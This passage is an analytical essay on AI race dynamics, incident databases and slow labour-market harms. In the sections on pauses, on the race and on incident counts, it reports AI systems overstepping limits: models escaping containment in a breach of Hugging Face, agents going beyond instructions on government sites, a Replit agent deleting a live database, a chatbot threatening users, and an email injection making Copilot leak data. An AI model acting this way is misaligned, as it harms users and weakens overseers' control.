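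Companies have also become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their large general-purpose models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the average score as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The main gaps in disclosure were in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. Secrecy about effects makes harms harder to find and correct, so the fall in scores gives the race premise some support.

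The index's average score is weak support, though. A company might hide its training data from competitors, but it might equally hide it from authors who could sue. The average also depends on which companies and questions the index includes each year. In the race model, secrecy about capability makes everyone safer. Disclosures about accidents and safeguards would help most, but a single score does not separate these from trade secrets.

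### Evidence that companies can slow down

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a Keep The Future Human essay against building AGI, claims that once competitors think in terms of a race, "no participant can stop unilaterally". However, OpenAI stopped unilaterally twice in 2026, at least for a while.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach and early signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, and reported "great cost and delays"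 to its research. OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to slow down in these circumstances, so in this case it followed a voluntary rule despite competitive pressure.

OpenAI announced the second pause in September, hours after disclosing that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. The incidents happened in the summer, so they do not show that the August safeguards failed.

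OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

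Together these decisions are good evidence that competition does not always override caution, because they delayed OpenAI and cost it money while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pauses were short and covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August and had launched the model by early September. The first pause came after the models had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic carried on training, so OpenAI's pauses did not automatically lead rivals to pause.

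OpenAI does not think separate pauses are enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs writes that the company will slow or stop unsafe development, but that the industry also needs shared standards and the United States needs mandatory rules (Lehane, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a coordinated pause with rival developers, although Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be hard to reach. A developer in the table should behave this way, because each would rather have 50 per cent than 40 but neither can get there alone. OpenAI's position is therefore odd evidence against the premise, since a company that asks for rules to restrain everyone is partly admitting that the race is hard to leave.

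### Can governments apply the brakes?

In June 2026 the US government intervened with AI companies, somewhat as aviation regulators had with Boeing. Anthropic revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. President Trump had signed an order creating an officially voluntary programme for testing leading models before release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the programme works as compulsory licensing, and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

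A government can stop a release within days. The government's action in June was much cruder than aviation safety regulation, which has published standards and an established way to show that an aircraft meets them. Limits on release also don't prevent accidents during development. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so restricting sales would not have stopped them.

Competition between states is restrained even less. At a meeting in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Condon reports that Trump afterwards ruled out "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot". After another meeting in November, Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a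 new front*. Talks like these could reduce enmity, which in the race model is one of the few things that removes the danger altogether. So far they have produced no known binding limit on either country.

Competition seems to pressure AI companies to take more risk, but they do not always do so. Testing the race premise fully would also require measuring how fast AI spreads and how fast people correct its harms, which nobody has done for AI as a whole. OpenAI took weeks to strengthen its safeguards after the July breach. That is quick for most industries, but it might still be too slow if models improve substantially in that time.

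### Which harms come from the race?

Competition among AGI developers may be dangerous even if it has caused little of the harm that AI has done so far. One way to judge whether it caused a particular harm is to ask whether that harm would have happened if nobody had been trying to build AGI.

The Hugging Face breach probably would not have happened if OpenAI had not been trying to build AGI. OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could hack, and it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. A company that made only spam filters would have had no such model to lose control of. The role of competition is less clear. An AGI developer with no rivals might have run the same test with the same weak containment, though under less pressure to hurry.

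Microsoft's search chatbot, by contrast, has a very clear link to competition, but the harm it caused was slight. When the company launched it in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks of the launch, the chatbot had threatened users. Microsoft soon reduced the harm by limiting the length of conversations.

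Other well-known harms have little to do with AGI. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, using the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing the road. Police forces wanted to identify suspects, and carmakers wanted to sell cars that partly drove themselves, long before companies were competing to build the most capable chatbot. The same is true of the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Companies compete to sell all of these products, but this ordinary commercial competition would continue even if every AGI project closed.

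The two groups have started to overlap, because companies now build ordinary products on general-purpose models. An insurer whose chatbot gives a customer false advice may be using a model that exists only because OpenAI or Google is racing to build AGI. The race also makes such models better and cheaper, which encourages more firms to use them, so the race's share of the total harm is likely to grow, even if it is small today.

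This matters less to the accumulation argument than it may seem, because the conclusion is about the development of AI in general. A wrongful arrest can count towards the harm premise whoever made the software. Harms can also outlast efforts to correct them even without competition. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match in 2023, three years after they arrested Williams, and the city agreed to tighter rules on face recognition only in 2024. The harm continued because the police department, which had no competitors, was slow to reform.

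A halt to frontier training might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would not have helped Williams or Brown. Campaigners who want to prevent collapse by stopping the race to build AGI are counting two harms that would have happened anyway if they cite all four cases. The other two did limited damage. The better reason to worry about the race is that the models involved in the Hugging Face breach escaped from a company that was trying to contain them, and its competitors are building models with similar skills.

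## Databases of AI harms and what their counts mean

The Hugging Face breach is Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database, one of several harm catalogues that collect and classify reports of AI incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 148 new entries, along with fake nude photographs of schoolgirls, invented quotations in court filings and a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

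Anyone looking for evidence for the harm premise is likely to start with these databases. They contain thousands of cases, and their yearly totals are rising steeply. The totals depend on how much harm AI does, but also on what journalists report and how editors classify those reports.

### The main catalogues

Three of the best-known catalogues collect their own reports, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries in one of them.

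| Catalogue | Who runs it | What it covers | Where reports come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Volunteers, who mostly submit news articles |
| AIAAIC Repository | An independent project founded by Charlie Pownall | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public sources, which people select by hand |
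| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries | Events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, with hazards listed separately | News articles, which software collects and sorts |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | The incidents in the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database |

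The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, depends heavily on a small group of volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, and contained 1,460 incidents by then. Most contributors submit news stories they come across, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages. Human editors check each submission against the database's definition of an incident and group reports of the same event. The definition requires only an alleged harm, so an entry does not establish that AI was at fault, and most titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

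The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news service groups articles that seem to describe the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. An incident is an event in which AI led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. By spring 2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Quoting the combined total of 14,530 as a number of harms overstates the OECD's count by more than half, because the total includes hazards.

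The monitor can also count one event several times. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can record a lawsuit or feature article from months later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

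*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") as a manually curated collection. Its scope is wider than that of the AI Incident Database because it includes automated systems that may not use AI, and because "controversies" can cover public disputes about a system as well as harm. Its total is therefore not a count of AI harms alone.

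Adding the catalogues together would count many events more than once. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three catalogues that collect their own reports, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. After they screened out hazards and combined records of the same event, 9,001 incidents remained. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

The MIT tracker uses language models to classify each incident from the reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, severity and level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. It adds no incidents of its own, so an article that cites both the tracker and the database cites the same events twice.

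The MIT AI Risk Repository lists possible risks rather than recorded harms, so it can include a risk even if nothing of the kind has ever happened. It combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 types. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the list with 1,901 real incidents and found at least one example of 22 types. This is good evidence that the risks are not mostly imaginary, but a single example was enough for a type to count.

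### From event to entry

In October 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this case, taken from the AIAAIC Repository, in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a catalogue. The Baltimore case passed all of them easily:

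1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone can notice it. A student in handcuffs knows that something has gone wrong.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI contributed. The alarm came from the detector, so the connection was obvious.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and it survives. An armed police response to a school leaves plenty of records.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches somebody who reports it. Journalists covered the story widely.
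5. Capture: the catalogue's editors or software find the report. AIAAIC's editors did.
6. Scope: the report fits the catalogue's definition. A machine's mistake that led to a child in handcuffs clearly fits.

Researchers then have to classify the incident. Jiao and colleagues classified the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms, because there was no physical injury, and the wider harm as an erosion of due process. They recorded the main failure as an unreliable system. They also noted that no human had to confirm the alarm before police responded, but their method allowed only one main failure per incident. The case is therefore counted only as a technical failure, although better oversight could have prevented the arrest.

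Other events take years to enter the database. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly after a false lead from face-recognition software. The AI Incident Database added her case in 2026, in the same batch as the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who used the database in 2022 to count wrongful arrests in 2021 would have missed her case.

Many harms probably go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The people it turns down do not know why, none can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

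Companies seldom report their own AI incidents to investors. Firms that sell shares in the United States must disclose risks that could affect their finances, so Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies responsible. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the event.

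Companies' disclosures also depend on who suffers. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, a student using Google's Gemini chatbot received a message telling them to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the kind of risk involved in the chatbot incident, but not about the kind that hurt the news sites. Investors had more reason to care about the chatbot incident, although the loss of traffic may have done more damage to Turkish society.

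This comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had links to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. They warn that relying on the media makes large companies in English-speaking countries look more prominent than they are.

### How slow harms drop out of the count

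Small differences at each filter can produce a huge difference in the final count. Suppose that two kinds of AI harm each happen 1,000 times a year and do equal damage each time. One is vivid, like a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. The other is slow, like a lender's faulty model gradually shutting a neighbourhood out of credit. Let each vivid event have a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, and each slow one a 50 per cent chance. These figures are invented. The chances of passing all six filters are:

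*vivid harm:* 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

*slow harm:* 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

The catalogue would contain about 531 vivid events and 16 slow ones. A vivid event is less than twice as likely as a slow one to pass any single filter, but 34 times as likely to pass them all and reach the catalogue. A reader who judged damage by the number of entries would attribute 97 per cent of it to vivid events, when they caused half.

Better reporting can also make danger appear to grow. If journalists learned to recognise faulty lending models, the slow harm's chance of passing the attribution filter might rise from 50 to 78 per cent. With the other filters unchanged, the number of slow entries would then rise by more than half, even though the amount of harm had stayed the same.

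In the study of incidents involving children, sexualised images are the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use has 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects which cases reach the public, so it may not match how common each harm is. A fake nude image can lead to a police investigation, but a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that anyone could report.

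The study's researchers had codes for desensitisation, lost creativity and falling trust in public information, but did not assign them to any of the 1,331 incidents. This may be partly because they recorded only one direct and one wider harm per incident. The zeros are very weak evidence that AI does not cause these harms, because a news-based catalogue would probably not include them even if it did.

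The study also takes most of its incidents from one of its three catalogues. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them, or 86 per cent, while the AI Incident Database supplied only 47. All the accounts come from adult third parties, such as journalists, litigants and regulators, and none from children themselves.

### The counts so far

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. According to Stanford HAI, the total rose 55 per cent from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The monitor collects news automatically in many languages, which raises its count, and duplicates inflate it further.

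Yearly totals also change after the year has ended, because editors keep adding older events. Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, only 56 describe events from those three months, going by the dates in Atherton's list. Another 88 describe earlier events, including 53 from before 2026, and four have no date. A jump in new entries can therefore mean that editors have been working through a backlog.

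Atherton sorts the new entries into ten themes:

| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence and propaganda | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Driverless vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of synthetic media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
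| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Policing, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

This is the latest breakdown by type, but it does not rank the dangers. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and they make up more than half of the political theme. Atherton had noticed fake videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. If he had chosen Albania instead, the database might have shown almost no AI propaganda in Kosovo. He says that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

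The bottom of the table is equally hard to interpret. Lost jobs are central to Kasirzadeh's scenario and one of the harms on Bales's list, yet only five entries concern jobs, prices or profiling. The table cannot show whether AI has done little economic damage so far or whether such damage is not usually reported as a news story about one event.

A breakdown by severity would be more useful for judging the risk of collapse, but the available ratings are unreliable. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Statisticians conventionally call this level "fair".

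Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well. So a model can rate about as consistently as a person, but that is a low standard when two people disagree so often. The study was also very small. MIT planned to reclassify the whole database with a better model and revised instructions, so earlier severity figures deserve little weight.

A simpler approach is to ask whether anyone was harmed at all. The Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues' catalogue of 487 cases involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, separates realised harm from demonstrations that harm is possible. In July 2025, a programming agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make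 Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. This counts as a demonstration because there was no evidence that any customer had lost anything.

Only 184 of the 487 cases, or 38 per cent, involved realised harm. Of the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 did, or 24 per cent. This share depends heavily on who publishes. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten most common sources, it rose to 40 per cent, because security researchers who publish many demonstrations had lowered it. The figure describes the mix of reports in the registry, not how often an agent's mistakes cause harm.

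### The missing denominator

If AI caused 200 incidents in a billion uses one year and 300 incidents in three billion uses the next, the count would have risen by half even though the risk per use had fallen by half. To tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, one has to divide incidents by the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, as road-safety researchers can divide deaths by miles driven. The catalogue entry for the one false alarm at the school near Baltimore does not show how many students the detector had scanned without incident, or how often it had raised false alarms before.

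Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as:

*recorded incidents* = *amount of use* × *harm per use* × *share of harms recorded*

The 55 per cent rise from 2024 to 2025 is the combined change in all three. Use grew much faster. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December. The count alone cannot show whether harm per use fell. If AI use as a whole tripled between the two years and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by almost half. But if editors and journalists caught only half as large a share of the harms in 2025 as in 2024, it did not fall.

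The number of ChatGPT users is also a poor denominator for much of the database, because many incidents there involve other kinds of AI. Calculating how often face-recognition software produces a false match would require the number of police searches, and a rate for driverless cars would require the number of miles driven.

For some harms the calculation is possible, with a good deal of guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often Americans who sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm got a response that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. OpenAI had published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning, about 0.15 per cent in a given week, and test results from which the researchers worked out how often its models responded badly. They applied those figures to all chatbots and got these results:

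| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Almost halved |

The researchers estimate that total harm grew much less than the sixfold increase a person would infer from the database alone. They also estimate that the number of bad responses rose by more than a million, even though the chatbots became considerably safer per conversation.

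The estimates are rough. OpenAI's test used "challenging" conversations, on which models probably did worse than usual, so the estimated number of bad responses may be too high. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently from ChatGPT, especially the companion characters popular with teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their figures, they found a 59 per cent chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10 per cent chance that both had risen, and a 32 per cent chance that the data were inconclusive. They could not determine a trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because nobody knows how many attacks criminals attempt.

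### Incidents relative to use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, attempts a broader comparison of incidents with use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages four series: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on abuse that the companies detected or heard about. Its use index combines numbers of users, messages sent, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending on AI models. Both indexes start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index 19.26, so incidents relative to use had fallen by about 80 per cent.

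The size of the fall depends a great deal on which figures they compare:

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Ratio at the end, as a share of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19.3 times | 20% |
| AI Incident Database and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
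| OpenAI's abuse figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

The last row is the only one in which both figures come from the same company, and it shows a fall of only 12 per cent. It covers a single year, and OpenAI may have found more abuse because it was looking harder, but the result is still much less reassuring than a fall of 80 per cent.

Trout and colleagues tested their result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions they tried. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only company figures remained, and these were incomplete for 2023. The test shows that no single series is responsible for the result, but it would not reveal a bias that affects most of the series.

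The incident counts have acknowledged biases and other limits. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked. The measure of use is also doubtful, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches whether or not people ask for it. Businesses have good reason to hide their failures, so nobody knows how many failures occur.

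The most serious problem is that people may stop reporting incidents as AI becomes routine. A chatbot inventing a court case was news in 2023 but barely newsworthy by 2026. Trout and colleagues suspect that this growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of increased media attention. If so, part of the apparent improvement is a fall in the share of harms that people record.

Even a real fall in incidents per use would not refute the harm premise, because a society has to cope with the total damage, and by this index the number of incidents almost quadrupled in two years. Similarly, road deaths can rise while cars become safer per mile, if people drive enough extra miles. The worst incidents also seem to be getting worse. A typical story in 2022 was that an Air Canada chatbot had invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in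 AI search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and bereaved families were suing chatbot companies over deaths. Trout and colleagues treat this as a sign of rising severity, although we can't infer how losses are distributed from a handful of prominent lawsuits.

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders about AI incidents in their organisations rather than relying on news reports. The share reporting any incidents was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. These answers depend on what managers notice and are willing to admit.

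### Which conclusions the counts support

Catalogues are most useful as evidence that a kind of harm happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a weapons detector can lead to a child being handcuffed, even if we don't know how often such detectors are used. The entries also support part of the harm premise because they span courts, schools, elections, hospitals and roads. Once duplicates are removed, a count can also serve as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a catalogue that counts some events twice probably understates most kinds of harm, because so many go unreported.

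In the Agent Incident Registry, 54 per cent of cases involving fully autonomous systems led to realised harm, compared with 8 per cent of those involving assistants. This gap may partly reflect how the cases arose, since most of the assistant cases came from researchers demonstrating a weakness, while many of the autonomous systems were already in use when they failed. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates or the effect of autonomy.

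Trends are almost as difficult to infer from the counts. The Kosovo entries and the declining novelty of chatbot errors suggest that the share of harms reporters and editors miss changes over time, so the bias may not cancel out when comparing two years. The 55 per cent rise is evidence that people are recording more incidents, and weaker evidence that more are happening. It does not show that a typical AI system has become more dangerous.

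The counts are least useful as a measure of total damage, because every entry counts as one, however much harm it describes. The 148 new entries include both an American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system allegedly played a part, and a flyer from the city of Spokane that resembled a local designer's artwork. In the search for chatbots and self-harm, some entries from 2025 concerned one person, while a few summary reports accounted for between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Total damage could therefore grow much more or much less than the number of entries.

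Catalogues also leave out the harm that AI prevents. If driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, replacing the drivers will add entries to the AI Incident Database while reducing the number of people hurt. Measuring the net effect would require crash records for both driverless taxis and human drivers. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are common, such as sexual deepfakes, or that occur in private, such as in conversations about suicide.

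## Slow harms to work, trust and judgment

Incident databases mostly miss slow harms, so testing whether AI harms jobs, elections or mental health requires payroll records, surveys and experiments. Unlike a list of bad events, these sources can also show a benefit or no effect.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls the habit of overlooking slow harms "trajectory neglect". The paper argues that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A developer that checks a chatbot's answers one at a time might find each one acceptable and wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe to consult every day for years.

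Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider alternatives.

The idea comes partly from research on social media, which found that users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. A chatbot might create a tighter feedback loop because it can write a new answer to a person's latest objection, while a social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts. A chatbot with memory can also draw on earlier conversations, for example by using what it learned about a person's work in advice about their marriage.

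Li and colleagues say that the comparison with social media suggests mechanisms to investigate but does not prove that repeated use of AI is harmful. Even the evidence on social media is mixed. In one study, using it more was linked to feeling better for some adolescents and worse for others, with little or no link for the rest.

Whether small effects add up to a large one depends largely on how long each lasts. In an invented example, every reassuring answer raises a user's confidence in a mistaken belief by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If the effect never wears off, 300 answers raise confidence by 30 points. If half of the accumulated effect wears off before each new answer, the total increase never exceeds 0.2 points. Only studies that follow people over time can show which pattern is closer to the truth.

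The thesis can't replace evidence of actual damage, because no one can tell whether a harm exists if it leaves no trace.

### Young workers in America

Of the slow harms, those to employment are the easiest to measure, because payroll companies and governments keep employment records for millions of people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment by age.

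They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

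The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers, not because a fifth of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did elsewhere. Workers of this age make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the exposed occupations at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2 per cent of employment in the sample.

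It is uncertain whether AI caused the decline, but two patterns suggest that it contributed. The decline is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so high borrowing costs probably don't explain all of it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations directly, using firms with records back to 2018. They then adjusted for other differences between the occupations:

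| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8-point gap is no longer statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3.

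Graduates may be struggling for some reason unrelated to AI, or language models may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. They also say that the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

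Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, because vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had diverged earlier, particularly during the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it.

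Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in junior jobs. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the effect of AI largely disappeared once they separated it from the effect of working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found most of the gap. The two teams studied different countries and outcomes, so both results could be correct.

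### Do other countries show the same thing?

France has a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, published by the French central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, among people aged 21 to 29, hiring on these contracts fell from November 2022 to March 2026 by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The fall in the exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

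However, fewer young people also left these jobs. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. A firm that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its workforce would shrink only slightly, but applicants would have far fewer openings. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

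In Sweden the effect was smaller. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report in *Same Storm, Different Boats* that by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3 per cent.

Canadian studies have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment. Mehdi and Frenette, who work at Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Some of the differences they did find began before AI tools were widely available. A newer study from the same agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan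 study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

That last finding matters because unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 passed 20 per cent by the middle of 2026. Most teenagers with jobs work in shops, restaurants and similar places, where a language model can do little of the work, so something else must explain much of the problem. AI may still have added to it in some occupations. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports little evidence of a large effect overall, but some signs that work has become harder to find in the jobs most exposed to AI.

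### Layoffs, unemployment and inequality

Companies sometimes attribute layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would predict. However, a graphic designer who has been laid off is unlikely to get one of those jobs.

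The layoff count could be too high or too low. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. But the count also excludes reductions in trainee hiring, the main effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

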